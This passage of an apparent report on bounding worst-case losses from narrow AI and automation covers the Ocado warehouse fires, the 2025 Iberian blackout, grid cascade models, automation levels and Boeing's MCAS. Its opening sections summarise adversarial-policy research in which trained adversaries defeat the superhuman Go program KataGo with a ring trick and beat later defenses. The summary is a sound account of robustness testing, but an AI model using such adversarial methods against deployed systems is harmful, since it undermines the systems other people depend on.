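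Adding an actuator can raise the largest possible loss. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm at a tournament in Moscow broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The arm would have been just as dangerous with a weak chess program.

Without a robot arm, a game-playing program can fail spectacularly and do almost no harm. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes an "adversary", a second program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then to capture the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of look-ahead per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

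Defending against this has proved difficult. The original adversary won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo with 4,096 steps of search, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, although KataGo is already superhuman with 64. They tested three defenses:

- **Training on ring positions.** KataGo's developer had done this since December 2022, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary. But with further training, the adversary won 92 percent of its games again. Against a version from May 2024 with 65,536 steps of search, another adversary still won 56 percent.
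- **An arms race.** An attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender did well against the earlier attackers, but a newly trained adversary beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 steps of search. Training this adversary took less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the defender.
- **A different neural network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional level. The ring attack beat this program too.

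One of the adversaries also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, loses most games against opponents who use a trick that amateurs can easily learn to defend against. This is about as bad as a performance failure gets, but the only losses were some games of Go and the electricity used to play them. A regulator can therefore leave KataGo alone even if it is unreliable.

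The experiments are less reassuring about domains where the largest possible loss is high. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy place to build a robust system. The program's average play is far better than people's, and an opponent can attack it only with a limited set of legal moves. If strong average play doesn't protect a program there, a voltage controller's excellent record is weak evidence of what it would do in the situation an attacker looks for. This is a reason to calculate the maximum loss over every permitted policy, not only over the behavior seen in tests.

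### Warehouse robots

Warehouse robots have motors and batteries, and Amazon has more than a million of these robots. Its robotics vice president, Scott Dresser, gave that figure to Ars Technica in an interview relayed by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Most only move things. A low robot drives under a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the product. Only a few thousand are arms that handle products or parcels.

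Warehouse picking robots make many mistakes, but nearly all have minor consequences. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks products from the high and low compartments of a shelf. In the first three months of 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent. Planning failed for about 19 percent of requests, and those jobs went to a person. Such a failure means an extra trip for the shelf and perhaps some congestion on the floor.

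Amazon also wants AI to coordinate the fleet. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) presents models that learn to predict robots' movements from data on hundreds of thousands of robots. In June 2026 the company unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts (Reuters, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). People can instruct this robot in new ways, but the largest loss it can cause still depends on what it can lift, hit or set on fire.

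Two fires at warehouses of Ocado, a British online supermarket, give an idea of how large the worst loss at an automated warehouse could be. Ocado's robots run on rails on top of a grid of stacked bins and lift out the ones needed for customers' orders. The warehouse at Andover in Hampshire had two grids, each about 120 meters long, 80 meters wide and 6 meters high, with no room inside for people.

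The Andover fire began at 01:41 on 5 February 2019, when electricity arced while a robot was charging. This was an ordinary electrical fault, and the routing software had no part in it. A fault in the battery charger set fire to the robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes what happened next. The automatic detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it only at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire started.

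By then the fire was too deep inside the grid for anyone to reach. Crews from seven fire services fought it over four days and lost the whole building. The authority's later report, *Presentation* (2019), concluded that nothing they did after arriving could have saved it. Outside intervention came after an hour, too late to count as a limit on the largest possible loss. The insurer, FM Global, had designed the sprinklers to contain a fire until firefighters arrived. Andover was close to the case insurers imagine when they estimate a maximum foreseeable loss, in which the sprinklers are off at a critical time and the firefighters are late.

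Ocado Group's *Final Results* for 2019 show that the company wrote off £96.9 million of property and equipment and £5.5 million of stock. The warehouse had handled about a tenth of Ocado's orders, and the company planned to cut 400 jobs.

The fire also forced about 100 nearby residents to leave because a cylinder holding three tonnes of ammonia might explode, as BBC News' *How fire destroyed Ocado warehouse in Andover* explains. ITV News' *Industrial estate evacuated over toxin and explosion fears after Ocado warehouse blaze* (2019) reports that the fire service evacuated properties within 500 meters, plus a 1.6-kilometer stretch set by the wind direction. Ocado Group's *Andover update* (2019) describes the hazard as pressurized refrigerants. Firefighters removed the gas safely and the residents went home.

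The robots were not meant to handle the ammonia, but a burning robot could reach it. Three tonnes is only 6% of the lower threshold for ammonia under the Seveso rules, so a site can be far below the threshold and still endanger its neighbors. An estimate of the largest loss the robots could cause would have missed the residents if it had covered only the grid, much as Williams and Yampolskiy missed the person on the floor.

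The second fire, at Erith in London on 16 July 2021, started with the robots' movements. *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine *Ingenia*, describes two grids in the warehouse, each with more than 1,700 robots that passed each other at up to 8 meters per second with less than 10 millimeters to spare. A central machine-learning system planned their routes and contacted each robot ten times a second. It let a robot enter a square only after the previous one had reported leaving it. The designers expected this to prevent collisions even if a robot broke down.

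In 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's Erith warehouse and started a fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gives no reason for the collision, so the cause could have been a routing error or a mechanical fault. Fifteen fire engines and about 100 firefighters attended (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). The sprinklers worked, the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid, and nobody was hurt. Vans were delivering from the site again two days later.

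The fire disrupted sales as well as destroying equipment. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the company lost about 300,000 orders, worth £35 million in revenue, in the seven weeks after the fire. It expected a net cost of around £10 million after insurance. Other Ocado warehouses took over some of the orders, the kind of substitution that Perrow associates with loose coupling.

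Ocado credits the small damage at Erith to its fire precautions, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019. Some of its changes after Andover probably reduced the largest possible loss. For example, it removed the plastic lids from its robots, a simple application of Kletz's method. Better detectors and working sprinklers make a large fire much less likely, but they do less to limit the largest possible loss, since someone could switch the sprinklers off again. Judging by these two fires, the worst a warehouse robot could cause is roughly the loss of the building and its contents, plus a danger to the neighbors that depends on what else is stored there.

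That is a large loss for a grocery-picking machine, but the damage had clear limits. The Andover fire wasn't purely local, because it forced out residents who had no connection with the warehouse. But it didn't set off fires at other warehouses, and the rest of Ocado kept delivering. Fire codes, insurance and ordinary liability already deal with losses of this kind.

### Rare disasters and harm that spreads

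A regulator who looked only at the largest possible loss might be far too strict, because the worst case usually takes a lot of bad luck. Perrow points out that hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential for disaster had operated for decades, but there was only one Bhopal. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad, but the other conditions did not hold in any of them. A disaster on that scale requires a large amount of toxic or explosive material, and either wind blowing the wrong way or a spark. People have to live nearby, in houses that let the gas in, without a warning or any knowledge of the danger. The plant's emergency response also has to fail.

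Without one of these, the accident may stay small. A vapor cloud that could have destroyed a Florida suburb formed at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England wrecked the plant and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were there and many residents were out shopping. In 1963 a landslide into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy pushed a wave over the dam, killing about 2,000 people without any warning. When the Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976, people had a few hours of warning and only a few died.

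This is a good argument for considering probability as well as the ceiling, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Even if each of those 17 releases had a 16 percent chance of becoming another Bhopal, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them did. Perrow doesn't find the record comforting. He suggests that the difficulty of killing hundreds of people at once may be one reason elites keep building risky systems.

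An outcome that rarely happens by chance can also become more likely when someone is trying to cause it. The ring of stones that defeats KataGo is rare in ordinary games of Go, but the adversary won 97 percent of the time because it steered the game toward that position. Someone attacking a chemical plant through its control system could likewise wait for wind that would carry a release toward people. For systems that an attacker can reach, it therefore makes sense to keep the estimate close to the largest possible loss and reduce it less for conditions that rarely coincide by chance.

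Another problem is that the ceiling is a single number, and two losses of the same size may call for different treatment. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) separate localized harm from harm that spreads widely and becomes irreversible. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for localized harm, since the damage from a mistake is limited. For harm that spreads, they want the people proposing an action to show with near certainty that it is safe before anyone takes it.

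Their reason is that some losses are "ruin", like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't keep playing. People who accept a small risk of ruin once tend to accept it again. If the risk is one in ten thousand each time, the cumulative chance of ruin reaches 63 percent after ten thousand repetitions and 99 percent after about 46,000. A company can rebuild a warehouse after a fire, so repeated small risks of fire don't add up to ruin in this sense.

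Taleb and colleagues also distinguish thin tails, where no single event matters much to the total, from fat tails, where one event can outweigh all the others combined. They reserve the precautionary principle for risks that are both fat-tailed and systemic. For fat-tailed risks with only local exposure, they recommend rigorous risk management, which seems right for a large automated warehouse but hardly necessary for Go.

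"The Precautionary Principle", by Taleb and others, is best known for its most disputed application, which classes nuclear energy as a local risk and genetically modified crops as a systemic one. It considers nuclear energy local, at least in small quantities, because the damage from an accident is large but far from global and has been studied extensively. Modified crops count as systemic because they can spread and cross irreversibly with wild plants. Perrow, however, puts nuclear plants in the worst cell of his chart and counts hundreds of deaths in a single accident as catastrophic. On Taleb's scale, a meltdown that contaminated a region could still be local. A safe harbor for "local" failures would mean very little if the word could cover a whole region, so a rule would have to state the scale. For most narrow AI, a site and its immediate surroundings seems a more useful limit than a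 continent.

The argument also has trouble with very small probabilities. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so any real chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. Taken literally, this would forbid almost anything if someone could describe how it might lead to global disaster, and it couldn't help anyone choose between two options that both carry a tiny risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, for example because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. A new technology has no comparable record, so someone still has to judge which disaster scenarios are realistic.

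Their practical advice is easier to use. They argue that an analyst can study how a system connects to everything else and tell from that whether harm could spread, even without knowing which failure will come first. At Andover that would have meant finding the ammonia, the nearby homes and the other warehouses that could take over the orders. A voltage controller is connected through equipment that belongs to many other companies, so an analyst can't work out its worst-case loss from the substation alone and would do better to start with the sizes of past blackouts.

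## How tight coupling spreads a fault through a power grid

A power grid is tightly coupled because its wires store almost no energy. Generators have to supply as much power as customers use at every moment. If a large plant stops, the other generators slow down slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current drops across the whole connected system. The drop from a sudden loss of generation in Atlanta can be measured in Albany, more than 1,000 kilometers away.

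Voltage also has to stay within limits, but it varies from place to place. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that produces reactive power raises it. A transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded.

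Relays enforce these limits. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency, and disconnects a piece of equipment when the reading passes a set threshold. This protects the equipment from damage but can spread an outage through the rest of the grid. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, for example, the power shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload and be disconnected too.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

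In April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within a minute and a half, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published an expert panel's final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarizes the causes, which include oscillations, weak voltage control and generators that disconnected. It lists no AI system among them, and the blackout involved ordinary automation and human operators.

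Power and voltage oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the first oscillation to faulty controls at a single solar plant. The second was a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Operators reconnected ten high-voltage lines, cut exports to France and switched off some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These measures damped the oscillations but left many lines lightly loaded and removed some of the equipment that held the voltage down.

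Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives the sequence that followed, from the panel's 472-page report:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
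| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation. |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The link to Morocco has already gone. |
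| 12:33:24 | The last connection, a direct-current link to France, disconnects, and the whole system collapses. |

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the local voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that the 500 MW cut removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, where relays then disconnected more generators.

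Operators watching the main transmission network would have seen little wrong at first. Just before the Granada trip, the voltage there was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), and Spain allowed up to 435 kV. But relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the transmission voltage is normal. The overvoltage that blacked out two countries stayed above 1.1 times the nominal level for only 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). That was too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents, which sets the threshold at 30 seconds.

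The panel found no single root cause. Several weaknesses had to coincide:

- **Passive renewable plants.** Spanish rules did not ask them to respond to changes in voltage.
- **Weak support from conventional plants.** Several large generators fell short of the voltage support that the rules required, and paid no penalty for it.
- **Manual reactors.** At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Operators had to switch the rest by hand and ran out of time.
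- **A thin margin.** The grid could run at up to 435 kV, while some generators had to stay connected only up to that same level.
- **Badly set relays.** Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the required delay.
- **Invisible rooftop solar.** Small systems disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

How much each party contributed is still in dispute. In April 2026 Spain's markets regulator opened a probe into both the grid operator and the power companies, as Bialek notes. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, emphasizes the operators' side and counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest power companies, paid for that review. The panel also couldn't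 establish why most of the final trips happened, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), so the account that high voltage caused one trip after another rests partly on inference.

The first trip removed 355 MW, about 1 percent of the more than 30,000 MW that Iberia eventually lost. On a day with better voltage control, it would probably have been a minor fault. The most damage a voltage controller could cause therefore depends on the condition of the surrounding grid, which can change within half an hour.

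### What stopped at the French border

The voltage problem was in Spain. Portugal required its renewable plants to help control voltage and had no disconnections until 12:33:18, but its grid collapsed with Spain's seconds later. France lost very little. According to *Foire aux questions* (2026) by RTE, the French grid operator, the effects there included the shutdown of a reactor at the Golfech nuclear plant and supply cuts of under 20 minutes in the French Basque Country.

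Relays on the border lines limited the spread of the blackout. Generators on a shared alternating-current grid turn in step, and these relays detect when the two sides have lost that synchronism. Once the Spanish generators fell out of step, the relays opened the lines. They respond to the loss of synchronism whatever its cause, so they worked even though high voltage had caused a kind of blackout that Europe had never had before.

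Disconnecting the lines did not help Spain, which had been importing power over the alternating-current connections as its own generators failed. The direct-current link had been less helpful, because it was set to carry a constant amount of power and kept exporting from Spain until the last seconds. A stronger connection might not have prevented the blackout. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that even twice the capacity would not have done so, as reported in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (2025).

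Power from across the same border then helped Spain recover. RTE re-energized one of the lines at 12:43, and Morocco reconnected at 13:04. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission system at about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain had restored 99.95 percent of demand, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, tried to restart on their own and failed, so they had to wait for power from their neighbors.

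### Cascades as a branching process

Mathematicians describe a cascade most simply as a branching process. One component fails and causes λ further failures on average, each of which causes λ more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ), as long as λ is below 1

If each failure directly causes an average of λ more, the expected total is 2 failures at λ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. Between 0.9 and 0.99, each failure directly causes only 10% more failures, but the average cascade grows tenfold. A grid can therefore become much more dangerous without any obvious change in how individual faults behave.

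If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual choice for independent rare events, the chance that the first failure causes no others is e^(−λ). At λ = 0.9 that is 41 percent, so many cascades would stop at the first failure even in a grid where the average cascade has ten. Above λ = 1 the formula for the average no longer applies, because a cascade may keep growing until it reaches the limits of the grid.

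λ isn't a fixed property of a grid. Dobson, Carreras and Newman, in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, report that in several models the risk of a cascade rises sharply once the load on the grid passes a critical level. In Spain, light loading on the lines helped to push up the voltage. An operator who relied on load alone to judge the danger would have missed it.

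Real outages only partly fit the model. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues grouped 10,942 automatic line outages from 14 years of a North American utility's records into cascades by their timing (*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, 2015). An outage after a gap of an hour or more began a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute began a new "generation" of failures. Of the 6,687 cascades they found, 84 percent ended in the first generation.

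Their counts also imply that a cascade becomes harder to stop once it has started. The first generation led to a second in 16 percent of cases, while later generations led to another about 55 percent of the time. The simple model uses the same λ throughout. Some of this increase may come from storms that knock out several lines within an hour, which the method would count as one cascade. But a weakened grid is also more likely to fail again, and the Iberian trips grew from 355 MW to 727 MW and then 928 MW.

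The failures can also jump long distances. Half of the successive generations of failures were more than 100 miles apart along the network, and an eighth were more than 400 miles apart. A safety zone around a substation would therefore not contain its failures the way a fire wall contains a fire.

### The sizes of blackouts

Blackout records give some idea of how large the worst case might be. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analyzed blackouts reported from 1984 to 2006 and found heavy tails, so very large blackouts are much more common than an exponential distribution would suggest. The chance of a blackout larger than x roughly follows a power law, x^(−α). For western North America, they estimated α at 0.98 when blackout size is measured by the demand cut off.

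With α close to 1, a blackout ten times as large is about a tenth as likely. If one blackout in ten exceeds 1,000 MW, then about one in a hundred exceeds 10,000 MW. If sizes followed an exponential distribution instead, only one in ten billion would be that large, and planners could ignore the possibility. Since the cost of a blackout rises at least in proportion to its size, Carreras and colleagues conclude that large blackouts in the western grid carry more risk than medium ones.

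The power law fit poorly for demand cut off in eastern North America. In European data, it covered only 15 percent of events when they were measured by undelivered energy, according to *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009). This doesn't seriously weaken the main conclusion, because the worst case depends on the tail, which by definition contains few events, but it does make precise estimates of the odds unreliable.

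Researchers disagree more about the cause. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, found that blackout data resemble the output of a model sandpile, which keeps returning to a critical state where one more grain can set off an avalanche of any size. On this view, growing demand pushes a grid toward its limits, and the upgrades that follow a blackout pull it back. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) objects that nobody has clearly explained how the grid would drive itself to that critical state.

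Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) offer a simpler explanation in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*. They propose that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do, so a blackout is huge when a line failure happens to cut off a huge city. In US data, the two exponents are very close. In their simulations of the German grid, at least 90 percent of blackouts involved a single disconnection, which doesn't look like a long chain of small failures. But their model covers overloaded lines, not voltage, and the Iberian grid did collapse through a chain of trips.

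The two theories lead to different remedies. If Nesti and colleagues are right, strengthening the network makes large blackouts only modestly less likely, and the money might be better spent on local generation and storage that help people get through one. Under either theory, the largest blackout so far is a poor estimate of the largest possible. No major North American interconnection has ever blacked out completely, and Carreras and colleagues say that one can't tell from the data whether a complete blackout is extremely unlikely or just hasn't happened yet.

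### Grids and the networks they depend on

A grid also depends on communications, which in turn need electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues modeled this in 2010, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, after a 2003 blackout in Italy. Their model has two networks, and each node in one needs a partner in the other:

1. Some nodes fail at random.
2. Every node that has lost its connection to the largest surviving cluster fails too.
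3. The partners of all failed nodes fail in the other network, which breaks that network into pieces.
4. The damage passes back and forth until it stops.

A random network in which each node has four links on average keeps a large connected cluster until about 75 percent of its nodes are gone. If two such networks depend on each other, they collapse when the initial failures reach about 39 percent. The collapse is abrupt, so a slightly larger initial failure can turn moderate damage into total loss.

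Critics object that the model counts a node as working if it has a connection, whereas a real grid can fail with every line in place, and electricity does not spread like an infection. Telephone exchanges and control centers also have batteries. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali and colleagues, 2017) tested a more realistic model and found that, in all but the most extreme case, closer links between the grid and its communications made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to control the grid during a cascade.

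In Iberia, communications failures delayed the recovery but did not start the collapse. The grid operators' voice systems kept working, while those at some distribution companies and power plants failed. This fits the critics' point about backup power better than it fits a model in which every failed component takes down its partner.

### What AI does in grid operation

Most automatic control on a grid is not AI. Relays act on fixed thresholds, and the regulators that hold a generator's voltage steady follow explicit formulas. Machine learning is best established in forecasting. Britain's system operator, for example, uses solar forecasts from the nonprofit Open Climate Fix, whose model takes in satellite images of clouds. A bad forecast can leave the operator short of power, but there is usually time for people and reserves to make up the difference.

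Other systems advise operators. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI program that searches reports of equipment outages. RTE has run competitions in which AI agents reroute power on a simulated grid, and one edition also scored the agents on whether they warned a human before failing.

Advice to operators may come too late in a fast collapse. According to EPRI, the software that checks the grid's security typically runs every five or ten minutes, and rapid switching can outpace it. Albustami and Taha designed a faster, non-AI method to predict which relays a disturbance will trip. In simulations it flagged every event that caused a second trip, and on the smaller test systems it found a way to prevent the trips whenever it calculated that this was possible. The method requires the relay settings, and in Spain many of these were wrong or unknown.

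Closed-loop control, in which software acts without waiting for approval, seems to be most common at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, trades and dispatches power from large batteries. On transmission networks, researchers have gone as far as a prototype machine-learning system for voltage control, installed in 2019 in the control center of China's Jiangsu province. It could compute an action in under a second, but it exchanged data with the control center only every five minutes, which is longer than the Iberian collapse took.

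Pressure to automate will probably grow, because the panel wants automatic shunt reactors and generators that respond to voltage automatically. Neither requires AI, and a simple rule that engineers can test may be better. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in electricity supply, however narrow it is. This criterion is closer to a test of consequences than Aguirre's count of properties is, and it would distinguish the voltage controller from the Go program.

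### Reserves, load shedding and islands

Grid operators already have several ways to loosen the coupling. One is to keep generating capacity in reserve, so that other plants can make up for one that fails. Continental Europe holds about 3,000 MW for the first seconds after a failure, enough to cover the loss of its two largest units. Anne Blavette of the École normale supérieure de Rennes explains that part of this reserve comes from plants that must keep some capacity free. Their owners therefore give up sales to maintain a reserve that is rarely used.

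The panel's simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade in Spain. More rotating mass in the generators, which slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. France has reactors that absorb reactive power and switch on automatically within 20 seconds. If Spain had had similar reactors and they had responded only when Granada tripped, they would have come on about a second after the next disconnection. But the voltage had already been rising for almost a minute before Granada tripped, so they might have switched on sooner.

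Load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the system running. Automatic load shedding worked in July 2021, when a fault in France cut Spain off from the rest of Europe. Spain lost 2,500 MW of imports, according to Red Eléctrica's *Electricity supply restored in those areas of Spain affected by an incident* (2021). In 2025 Spain had lost a similar amount of generation by 12:33:18, but load shedding failed. Bialek explains that disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because it reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power.

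Islanding splits a grid into parts that can run separately. It protected France, but an island has to balance its own supply and demand, which is hard for a small one, as the failed restarts in Spain show. Permanent separation also limits how much power a grid can import in an emergency. Texas runs its own grid, with only small direct-current links to its neighbors. When it lost much of its generation during a winter storm in February 2021, the blackout did not spread to neighboring states, but Texas could import little of their spare power, so operators cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand. More than 200 people died in the storm and the outages.

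Some argue that grids are less tightly coupled than they look, because one source of power can usually replace another, as when a dam replaces a coal plant. Perrow lists this kind of substitution as a sign of loose coupling. Grids regularly lose large plants without customers noticing, and most of the cascades that Dobson and colleagues counted stopped at the first step.

Distant plants can replace lost power much more easily than lost voltage control, which has to be provided locally. On the day of the April 2025 blackout, only ten conventional plants in Spain were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south, where the trips began. A plant in the north could have replaced the 355 MW lost at Granada, but it couldn't have absorbed the 165 megavars of reactive power that had been absorbed there. Errors by a controller that only schedules generation are therefore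 fairly easy to compensate for, while a controller that sets voltage in a weak area may have no substitute within the few seconds available.

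## Advice versus direct control of machinery

A bad voltage setting does no harm until somebody or something carries it out. Software that only recommends settings has to get past an operator first, while software wired to the equipment can do whatever the wiring allows. Actuator authority is how far and how fast a system's outputs can change the world without a person's consent. It has five parts, which for a voltage controller look like this:

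- **What the output touches.** The controller might adjust one transformer, or it might also open the circuit breakers on a transmission line.
- **Range.** A transformer setting may move the voltage by a few percent, whereas a breaker takes the whole line out of service.
- **Rate.** A slow change gives relays, other plants and people time to respond.
- **Repetition.** Small steps add up if the controller may keep taking them. At 1 percent a minute, it could raise the voltage by about 10 percent in ten minutes unless something limits the total.
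- **Override.** An operator may be able to block the next command, but that doesn't always undo the earlier ones.

A smarter controller is less likely to misuse its authority, but the most damage it could do stays the same. This report therefore doesn't include intelligence among its criteria for whether a system can be contained.

### Levels of automation

Engineers usually describe automation by who makes the decision. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, roughly as follows:

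| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells a person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells a person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells a person only if it decides to |
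| 10 | Acts and ignores people |

Advice becomes control between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the system acts only if a person agrees. From level 6, it can act without that agreement, so an operator who is distracted has the same effect as one who consents.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital monitor can measure a patient's heartbeat with no human involvement while a nurse makes every decision about treatment. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation helped people in routine work but left them worse at coping when it failed, especially once the automation chose actions as well as analyzing information.

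The scale records who makes a decision but not how far its effects reach, which is a large gap. A thermostat at level 10 is harmless, while a flight control system at level 7 may not be. Some frameworks therefore limit the level of automation according to the damage a system could do.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was ordinary automation, not AI. It moved part of the aircraft's tail when a sensor reading crossed a threshold. It was a major factor in two crashes that killed 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

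The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward. They tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots control pitch mainly by pushing or pulling the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, the elevator can no longer counteract it.

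MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). A full command therefore took just over nine seconds.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS was originally designed to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and to activate only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further.

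As delivered, MCAS needed only a high angle of attack to activate, with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The delivered version could move the tail four times as far as the earlier version, and could do so based on a single sensor's reading. Both versions rank the same on the ten-level scale, because in both the computer acted without the pilot's approval.

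If a pilot used the trim switches on the control wheel to move the stabilizer back, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the reading was still high, commanded another movement. Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of position after four rounds.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but they only partly countered the last few. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that the force needed on the control column exceeded 100 pounds, above the legal limit of 75.

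Boeing had already built a more limited version of MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. That version moved the stabilizer once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. It used at least two sensors, and pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the control column, which did not work on the MAX.

### How Boeing classified the hazard

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it reasoned that pilots could hold the nose up with the column and then move the stabilizer back. According to the KNKT, this classification meant that aviation rules did not require Boeing to search in detail for single points of failure or to use a second sensor. The detailed search was required only for the two worst grades.

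Boeing's reasoning depended heavily on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test.

In its simulator sessions, Boeing also moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the sensor fault behind the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off airspeed and altitude alerts, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing never tested how pilots would respond to the stabilizer movement and these warnings together.

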